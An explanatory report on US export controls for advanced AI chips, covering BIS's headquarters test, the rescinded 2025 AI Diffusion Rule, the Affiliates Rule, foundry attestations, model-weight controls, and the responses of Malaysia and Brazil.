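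Johari said on November 18 that data centers should comply with the US rule. Malaysia's government asked Washington for clarification and was investigating alleged reexports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the rule's requirements.

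Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on December 1, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He said it would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. He had raised the issue with Trump at a summit in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

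The November 2026 rule's new country requirement covers advanced chips entering Malaysia or changing hands there, and it does not contain the condition Anwar described. It exempts American companies and applies to everyone else, which is nearly the opposite of what he said he would accept. He may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks. Either way, his statement does not show that Malaysia has accepted the chip rule.

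Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects of the US chip restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) reports that the rule could affect the government's planned supercomputer purchase and the private data centers that the Redata tax program is meant to encourage.

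The Brazilian software industry association, ABES, objected to the exclusion for American companies. It warned that the rule could raise costs, discourage investment and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones, according to Lucas. BIS has a practical reason to treat the two differently, because if chips go missing from an American company's data center in São Paulo, investigators can demand records from its US headquarters and penalize it there. But this doesn't make every Brazilian buyer a greater diversion risk, and a university that needs 16 chips for medical research has to file an application that a much larger American company avoids. BIS accepts comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so ABES and others can still ask for a broader exclusion.

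Brazil has another possible supplier in Huawei. By December 3 Serpro, the federal government's IT company, had finished testing Huawei's AI hardware and was negotiating to install it in government systems, Machado da Costa reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (2026). This is weak evidence for what Sacks had warned about in the Gulf, because Washington had announced the license requirement only 17 days earlier and Serpro had probably begun its tests before then.

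## When does a buyer's headquarters matter more than its location?

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, a Chinese company needed a license to bring A100s to Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy the same chips without one. BIS closed that gap on November 17, 2023, with section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. That section required a license for advanced chips going anywhere outside the United States to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

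This headquarters test often decides whether a sale needs a license at all, as with the H100 going to a Beijing company's office in Frankfurt. In countries such as Kazakhstan, where every buyer needs a license, the test replaces the usual presumption of approval with a presumption of denial. A buyer in China needs a license even if its headquarters is elsewhere, as a German carmaker's factory in Shanghai does.

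### How to find a buyer's headquarters

The seller first checks the item's classification. The 2023 requirement covered both tiers of advanced chip (3A090.a and 3A090.b), the computers that contain them, and related ".z" items. The ".z" items are goods classified elsewhere on the control list that contain one of these chips, such as a server that also counts as encryption equipment. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, June 2026) confirms that the test still covers such items.

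The seller then has to identify the company the chips are for and trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) uses the terms "ultimate parent" and "headquarters" without defining them. In ordinary business usage, the ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, and its headquarters is where its executives run it. This can be outside the country where the company is registered. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

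CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises sellers to trace a customer's "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who own it in the end. This is sensible, but it doesn't always settle the question. Several kinds of company are hard to classify:

- A Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a joint venture, so neither is clearly the parent.
- An investor in Beijing personally owns a company in Singapore. The investor controls it but is not a parent company.
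- A startup moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore and leaves most of its engineers in China.

Under the November 2026 rule, chip exporters, data centers and foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made these checks part of complying with its new control on data centers. A seller who checks should discover the Beijing investor. But the investor's ownership would not by itself show that the Singapore company is headquartered in China, and the seller might still have to ask BIS for an opinion.

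A buyer can also lie about its parent company. Section 744.23 is an end-user control, so a seller's liability depends on "knowledge". BIS later moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to section 742.6, where license requirements usually apply regardless of what the seller believes. BIS did not explain in its guidance how it would treat a seller whom the buyer had deceived.

### A Singapore subsidiary buying for a site in Malaysia

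Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Hangzhou, China, owns a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary orders 100 servers, each with eight H200s, for a data center in Johor, Malaysia. A manufacturer in Taiwan will assemble the servers and ship them directly to the site.

The servers are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, even though they never enter the United States. In early 2024, neither Singapore nor Malaysia was on the lists of countries where every buyer needed a license, so location alone would not have required one. The order needed a license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent was headquartered in Hangzhou. Where the subsidiary had its own office and what nationality its managers held made no difference.

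Since November 19, 2026, the order has needed a license both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the buyer's parent is Chinese. BIS reviews applications for Malaysia case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial here because the parent is headquartered in China, so the subsidiary will probably be refused. Under the January 2026 policy, the Hangzhou parent would have a better chance of getting the same H200s for use in China.

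Ownership of the servers matters more than ownership of the building. If a Malaysian company provides the building and power but the Singapore subsidiary buys the servers, the seller needs a license under the headquarters test. If the Malaysian company buys the servers and rents out computing time, the headquarters test doesn't apply to the purchase, though the November 2026 control on data centers might. If the Malaysian company later sells the servers to the subsidiary, that sale is a transfer within Malaysia, and the headquarters test applies to it.

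### Did the test lapse in 2025?

In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips (3A090.a) from section 744.23 into a new worldwide license requirement in section 742.6. The test for the weaker 3A090.b chips stayed in section 744.23. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and sellers began to ask whether the headquarters test for the most powerful chips still applied.

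If it had, the controls were perversely looser for more powerful chips. Selling a weaker data center chip to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary still plainly required a license, but a seller could argue that BIS would not enforce the requirement for an H100 or the newer, much faster Blackwell chips.

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced AI chips. On Sunday, May 31, BIS wrote in guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force for the most powerful chips and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

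The timing has other possible explanations besides the memo. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance came just after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office had found that BIS failed to give Congress and the office's head the required notice of its non-enforcement policy. BIS itself said it issued the guidance because it had received questions.

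BIS has the better argument about what the law required. It did not repeal the worldwide license requirement until November 2026, so the EAR required a license throughout the disputed year, whether the buyer was Chinese or Canadian, even if BIS had declined to enforce that requirement. BIS also says it promised only not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", and the headquarters test was already more than a year old when that rule came out.

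There is also a strong case that a gap existed in practice. BIS had told companies to disregard a requirement in section 742.6 without saying that one part of it survived, and took a year to correct the impression. CM Trade Law accepts BIS's reading but describes the guidance as closing "an ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback". A company accused of selling to a Chinese subsidiary during that year could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials spent the following week disputing whether their own policy had left the loophole open.

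### Were chips sold through the gap?

Nobody has published a count of the chips that sellers exported during the year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number was unclear and that Commerce, Nvidia and AMD had not immediately responded to requests for comment. According to Tech Times, the officials' dispute was partly over whether companies had used the gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

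Tech Times also states as fact that Chinese companies received advanced chips through subsidiaries they set up in the region. That account deserves caution because it names no buyers, gives the gap between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance as roughly 18 months when it was only about 12, and puts in quotation marks a sentence that does not appear in the guidance.

BIS's treatment of the chips' owners is better evidence that some sales took place. In the guidance, BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of advanced chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the EAR. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS would have had little reason to offer such relief if it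 were sure that no data center needed it. But the relief does not show how many did, and BIS may only have wanted to reassure nervous operators.

The relief matters because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars people from using, servicing or selling an item they know was supplied in violation of the rules. Without an exception, a technician who replaced a fan in an unlicensed server could commit a separate violation. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and that the term could cover several businesses involved in one data center. The firm advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

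BIS did not extend the same relief to sellers. It referred them to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which a company reports its own possible violations in the hope of a lower penalty. A Chinese subsidiary that received 1,000 Blackwell chips in 2025 could therefore keep running them while the dealer that supplied them remained at risk of prosecution.

### How the test differs from the 50 percent rule

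BIS has also tried to extend restrictions on listed companies to the companies they own. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 percent rule. If a company on the Entity List owned at least half of another company, directly or through intermediaries, the second company would face the same license requirements as its owner. BIS would add together the stakes of several listed owners, so stakes of 30 and 25 percent would be enough. It also applied the rule to owners on its list of military end users and to some owners under Treasury Department sanctions.

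The headquarters test depends on where the top company is, while the 50 percent rule depends on whether the owners are on a list. The two can give opposite answers for companies in the same building in Singapore:

| Owner of the Singapore company | Headquarters test | 50 percent rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| A Hangzhou company that is on no list owns all of it | License needed for advanced chips | No effect |
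| An Entity List company in Shenzhen owns all of it | License needed for advanced chips | Owner's restrictions apply |
| An Entity List company in Turkey owns all of it | No effect | Owner's restrictions apply |
| Two Entity List companies in China own 30 and 25 percent, and a Singapore fund owns the rest | Unclear, because no single company owns a majority | Owners' restrictions apply |
| An Entity List company in China owns 20 percent, and a Singapore company owns the rest | Probably no effect | A red flag, but no automatic restriction |

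The 50 percent rule also covers many more kinds of goods than the headquarters test, which applies only to advanced chips and products containing them. The restrictions on an Entity List company often extend to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office computers, so a subsidiary could lose access to those as well.

Companies can avoid both the ownership test and the headquarters test. A company on a US restricted-party list can reduce its stake in a buyer to 49 percent and keep most of its influence, so BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign. Selling shares may not be enough to avoid the headquarters test if the buyer still belongs to a Chinese group, but a company that moves its whole head office abroad may escape it. The headquarters test is usually easier to apply, because companies tend to publicize where they are headquartered but often keep their shareholders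 private.

The 50 percent rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. The rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

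The suspension makes less difference for AI chips than for other goods. A listed Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary still needs a license for H100s because its parent is headquartered in China. The suspension matters more for listed owners based in countries outside D:5, because the headquarters test does not cover their subsidiaries.

### Chip designers, foundries and packagers

Headquarters also affect whether a chip counts as advanced. A chip designer without a factory sends its design to a foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) or Samsung. The foundry makes the dies, the small pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and then the foundry or a separate packaging company mounts them in a package.

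A designer can understate how powerful its chip is, and the foundry may have no good way to check. Some contracts forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and a performance estimate based on the file can be wrong. In 2024, investigators found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC traced the die to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese designer, and stopped supplying that company.

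BIS responded with the January 2025 presumption that puts advanced logic chips in 3A090.a. It covers those made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, which includes the processors in most recent phones. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies three ways to overcome it:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
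3. A packager on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count without opening the design file by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter by the die's area. If the process fits 90 million per square millimeter, a die of 200 square millimeters counts as 18 billion transistors. One such die is under the limit, but two in the same package count as 36 billion and are over it. By comparison, the H100 has about 80 billion.

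Approved designers are companies that several US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join the list. BIS reasoned that such companies might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries in order to obtain restricted chips.

Authorized designers, which have not gone through that vetting, must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two groups of US partners. They must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it sends to BIS every quarter with a vetting form. The form covers warning signs such as a customer that appears to be overpaying.

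This status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, according to the Federal Register. After that date, a designer can remain authorized only if it has applied, and then only for 180 days.

### What changed for designers in November 2026

For some designers, the November 2026 rule removed the two routes based on counting transistors. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change applies to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly added countries. These designers now need approval or authorization. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the removed routes. South Korean companies could lose business because six of the 24 packagers on BIS's list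 are Korean.

Suppose a startup in Kuala Lumpur designs a 10-billion-transistor processor for security cameras. Samsung makes the dies, and Nepes, a Korean company on the list, packages them. Until November, Nepes could attest that the chip was under the limit and ship it as an ordinary product. Now, unless BIS has approved the startup, the chip counts as a 3A090.a data center chip and Nepes needs a license to send it to Malaysia.

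BIS had vetted a Malaysian packager, KESM Industries, and a Brazilian one, HT Micron, for the list. Their transistor counts are just as accurate when the designer is local. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. But a packager could count each part correctly and still not know that the buyer plans to use hundreds of them together. BIS can look for such a plan when it vets the designer, though a genuine camera company then has to wait.

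Designers in China cannot become approved or authorized, so if BIS has kept the eligibility rules from 2025, they now have no way to overcome the presumption. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, an attestation from TSMC or a listed packager could have cleared it. TSMC would now have to treat it as a data center AI chip and apply for a license to ship it to Xiaomi in China, even though nobody would use it to train a large model.

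A Chinese company would still face the license requirement if it moved its chip design team to Munich. The parent's headquarters would rule out the attestations, so the foundry would have to classify the team's chips under 3A090.a. The headquarters test would then require a license to deliver them to the team in Germany.

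## How would the 2025 worldwide license have worked?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last week of the Biden administration, would have required a license by default to sell an H100 anywhere in the world. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), the rule's official text, took effect on January 13, 2025, but gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so most of its provisions were never tested in practice.

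BIS had based its earlier chip controls on the view that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. The new rule also covered the risk from large quantities, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips running for months. BIS wanted clusters of that size built only where it saw little risk of diversion or misuse, so it needed a way to count chips going to countries it had never restricted before.

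### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

The worldwide requirement covered the more powerful tier of data center chips (3A090.a), the computers containing them and related items. Exceptions and review policies divided countries into three groups.

BIS put 18 allies and partners in the most favored group, where most buyers would not have had to apply for a license. Twelve are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said that their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and that their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

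Macau and the D:5 countries stayed under a presumption of denial, as did companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there.

All other countries fell into a middle group, where buyers could get chips up to certain limits. This group included India, Israel, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, as well as 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32.

Arms-embargo status therefore still determined whom BIS would refuse even a single chip. Each of the new exceptions for chips excluded D:5 countries and companies headquartered in them. If BIS had enforced the rule, the State Department's removal of Cambodia from its embargo list in November 2025 would have moved the country at once from a presumption of denial to the same default limit as India.

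For some middle-group countries, the new rule was looser than the 2023 rule. A hospital in Kazakhstan, which had needed a license for a single H100, could have bought hundreds without one. Buyers in Poland or Switzerland, who had needed no license for any number of chips, would have faced limits for the first time.

### The exceptions for allies, factories and small orders

The exception for allies, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let a seller ship to a company in one of the 18 countries if that company's headquarters and ultimate parent were also in one of them or in the United States. The company that would own the chips had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass them to anyone outside the favored group without permission from BIS, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's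 total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

A German carmaker could have bought H100s for Stuttgart this way, but a Polish bank could not have bought them for its Frankfurt office, because its headquarters was in Warsaw. The seller would have needed a license to supply the bank unless the order was small enough for another exception. The text was unclear about how BIS would review the application, because one paragraph gave a presumption of approval to anyone located in Germany, while another subjected companies headquartered in Poland to a limit.

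The second exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered the supply chain. Chips often pass through several countries before they reach a data center, because one company makes them, another packages them and a third builds them into servers. Companies outside Macau and D:5 could receive chips without a license to develop, produce or store these chips and servers, as long as the finished goods were going to customers outside Macau and D:5. Companies owned or controlled by a foreign government did not qualify. A private server factory in Mexico could have received 20,000 H100s, built them into servers and sent them on, and none would have counted against Mexico's limit. The factory would have had to keep records of how many chips came in and went out, and it could not have used them to train a model.

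BIS created a Low Processing Performance exception for small orders, which covered up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per recipient per calendar year. A recipient's ultimate parent counted as the recipient, so a group could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and had to notify BIS before any single shipment of about 200 H100s.

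BIS described 1,700 chips as far too few to train a frontier model, and the arithmetic supports this. The rule used 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) as the threshold for the most advanced models. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, which is typical of a well-run training job, 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform that many.

A separate exception, which BIS expanded from some countries to nearly all, kept the worldwide requirement from catching high-end gaming cards.

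### Country allocations

A middle-group buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year would have needed a license. BIS would have presumed approval until the buyer's country had received 790 million TPP in licensed chips, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 through 2027. After that, it would have applied a policy of denial. Chips exported before 2025 would not have counted toward this allocation, and chips that later broke or left the country would have stopped counting.

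Each country got the same default allocation, whether it was India, with 1.4 billion people, or Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave security assurances. The rule included a list for such countries, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

The rule required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year instead of the usual four, to stop companies from reserving chips they might never buy. BIS planned to post updates on how much of the allocations remained. The rule did not reserve a share for hospitals or universities, so a single large data center could have used up a small country's allocation in the first month.

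The allocation limited computing power, so buyers of newer chips would have received fewer of them. The 790 million TPP that would cover 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 B200s. These figures show how the main limits compare:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
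| Country allocation after full increase | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.8 million | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The conversions come out so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose the limits in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

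The country allocation would not have capped the total number of chips in a country, because BIS would have counted only the chips it licensed, not those exported under the low-volume exception. If 100 unrelated companies in India had each bought 1,700 H100s a year under the exception, India would have received 170,000 a year, more than three times its allocation for the whole period. Leaving these exports out of the count would have helped ordinary businesses, and it fits BIS's goal of preventing large clusters.

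### Validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS vets in advance so that sellers can ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS extended the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule then split it into a universal status and a national one.

Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allied countries. One authorization would let the company build data centers anywhere except Macau and D:5, within these limits:

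- It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to place the full 250,000. An installation of 70,000 would have exceeded a middle-group country's entire default allocation, but it would not have counted toward that allocation.

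National status was open to companies from the middle group too. Each grant covered one company in one country, with a chip limit that grew each quarter, from 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these numbers to keep each company about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Several companies in the same country could each have their own limit, and none of their chips would count toward the country allocation.

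To get either status, the company had to meet a long list of security requirements. It could have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, and it had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking gear from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, which would have ruled out a data center that relied on Huawei's equipment. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military needed an escort to enter. Twice a year, the company had to report how many chips it had and where they were.

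An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could prove that its chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long the chips took to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is no more than 150 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip appear farther away.

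The rule is less clear about how much a company's government had to do. One part allowed national status only if the two governments had an arrangement, while another said only that BIS "may" seek assurances first. If BIS had followed the stricter wording, a well-run data center could have failed to qualify because the governments were slow to reach an arrangement.

### An example from Poland

Three Polish buyers would have had quite different experiences in 2025.

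If a university in Kraków had ordered 800 H100s, the order would have come to 12.7 million TPP, less than half the low-volume limit. The chips could have shipped without a license once the university had signed a certificate and the seller had notified BIS.

If a cloud company in Warsaw had ordered 20,000 AI chips, the seller could have sent the first 1,700 under the low-volume exception but would have needed a license for the other 18,300. BIS would have presumed approval, and the license would have used up 37 percent of Poland's allocation.

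A telephone company then asks for 40,000 chips. Poland has room for about 31,600 more, and the low-volume exception covers another 1,700, so BIS would refuse about 6,700 of them. The telephone company could wait for the Polish government to negotiate a larger allocation, or apply for national validated status, which would let it have up to 100,000 H100s by the end of the year. It could also rent chips from an American company with universal status that has a data center in Poland.

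If the Warsaw cloud company had a parent in Shenzhen, it would have faced a presumption of denial for all 20,000 chips and could not have used any of these alternatives.

### Model weights

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first entry on the control list for AI model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS based the threshold on training computation because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and a developer can calculate it before training begins. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available.

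The entry included a worked example of the calculation. In a simple network, each weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate operation when the model processes an item of training data, which counts as two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes twice as many, or four. A model with N weights that trains on D items therefore uses:

Training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, an item is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers also had to count later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular job. If more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data that another closed model had generated, they had to add the operations used to train that model. This made it harder to stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers.

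Exporters needed a license to send these weights to any country. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. It reasoned that stolen weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied without limit. Companies from the favored countries could receive weights under the allied exception, even at a site in the middle group, if the site met strict security rules. One rule required that any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes per second.

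BIS left out open models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. A developer could also modify an open model without making it subject to the control if the further operations stayed within a limit, which was at least 2.5 × 10^25.

Closed models less capable than the best open model would also have been exempt, since nobody would have had a reason to steal them. The exemption would have grown each time someone published a stronger open model. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened US controls on American companies' model weights by publishing a stronger open model of its own.

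#### Weights trained abroad

BIS wrote a separate foreign direct product rule for model weights. The rule treated a data center as a factory and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR, so were any 4E091 weights produced with them. Because US law covers nearly all chips as powerful as the H100, the rule would have covered nearly all 4E091 weights too.

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s and wanted to install it on a customer's computers in Nairobi. The company would have needed a US license even though neither it nor the customer is American, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model afterward on Chinese chips would not have removed it from US jurisdiction.

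The company could still have let the customer use the model over the internet. The rule placed no new limits on applications or programming interfaces, because BIS wanted to control where the weights were rather than who could query the model. In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce used a letter to restrict two hosted models.

#### The warning for cloud providers

A foreign company could also train a model on rented chips in the United States and then take the weights home. BIS added a red flag for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the favored countries. The provider should ask whether the customer plans to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

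For example, an Indian company's California subsidiary might rent 20,000 H100s in Virginia to train a model. Giving the finished weights to the subsidiary in California would not be an export, but sending them on to Bengaluru would be. A cloud provider that never asked where the weights would go could be accused of helping with an export violation.

### The case for a worldwide license

BIS argued that it could not protect chips in places where it could not see the sales. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide license requirement would let it examine any risky sale and learn where the chips were, who had them and what they were for.

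The approach addressed several ways around the China controls at once. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not use the exceptions in any country. Smugglers could not avoid the rule by moving from Malaysia to the Philippines, because sellers would need a license or an exception to ship to either country. Validated data centers and buyers in allied countries had to agree not to rent their chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

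Later events strengthen this argument, because after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it had to deal with the same problems separately. It issued guidance on Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026, and that November it wrote a license requirement for five diversion hubs and another for data centers with Chinese customers.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the low-volume limit, because smugglers could use it. A shell company with no known Chinese parent could sign a false certificate and receive 1,700 H100s a year, and ten such companies could receive 17,000. The ban on distributors and the required notices would have given BIS records to trace the chips, but in many cases only after they had left. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with Chinese developers that are short of chips.

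The rule restricted chip rentals less than purchases. Validated data centers could rent chips to a Chinese company to run a finished model, or to train one using fewer than 10^26 operations. That threshold was high by Chinese standards at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold. BIS said it would restrict rentals for running models only if it applied the same restriction to data centers in the United States.

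Besides trying to stop China, the rule's designers wanted to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block. BIS considered this a security goal because US law says that staying ahead in technology is part of national security. The goal explains limits that do little to prevent smuggling. For example, the 7 percent limit would have stopped an American company from building its tenth data center in Poland, even if it was as secure as the first.

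### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and make American companies less competitive. The first complaint was weak because the rule had an exception for gaming cards, but the second was stronger. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft made a similar argument about the middle group, and wanted to keep the security standards for data centers but drop the limits on quantity.

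Defenders could answer that China had few chips to sell. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. A country that reached its limit in 2025 would therefore have had trouble replacing American chips with Chinese ones. But data centers last for many years, and a government that expects American supplies to run short has a reason to start working with Huawei early. This makes the objection that countries would turn to China stronger for 2028 than for 2025.

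Governments in the middle group objected to how BIS had sorted them. On the day the rule came out, two members of the European Commission said they were concerned about its limits on some EU countries, and that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The EU is a single market, but under the rule a company in Berlin would have needed US permission to send a large number of H100s to its own data center in Warsaw.

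BIS had published its two criteria but not how each country measured up, so a government could not tell what it would have to change to join the allies. Weak customs enforcement might have justified leaving out some countries, but it would not explain why Portugal and Switzerland got the same default allocation as countries with far less capacity to police exports. Through assurances between governments, a country could have doubled its allocation and its companies could have gotten national status. But this would have taken time, and each government would have been negotiating for something that its neighbors received automatically.

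It was also unclear whether BIS could run the system. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions. That seems low for a worldwide license requirement that also involved certificates and notices, unless most buyers fell under an exception that needed no filing. Delays would matter because a slow license can be as damaging as a refusal if the chips are out of date when they arrive.

The objections to the limits were stronger than the objections to the worldwide license itself. BIS could have kept the license requirement, the certificates and the security standards, but dropped the uniform country allocations or added more allies to the favored list. The United States would have kept most of its ability to detect diversion and had fewer disputes with friendly governments. But it would have had less control over where companies built the largest clusters, and BIS regarded that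 control as a central purpose of the rule.

### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the entire rule and that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), an alert from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, Jenner & Block reported. BIS also said the rule was holding back innovation and harming diplomacy with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

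The preliminary agreement with the Emirates that month shows how far the new policy departed from the old one. A year's supply of 500,000 chips, if all were B200s, would total 18 billion TPP, about 23 times the default allocation for all three years. American companies were to receive most of the chips and could have used universal status for some of them. But G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would, within two years, have exceeded even the 2027 limit for a national validated end user.

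The day BIS announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion and on the legal risks of using China's own advanced chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS can use guidance to warn a seller about a suspicious buyer in Malaysia, but not to require a license for every sale there.

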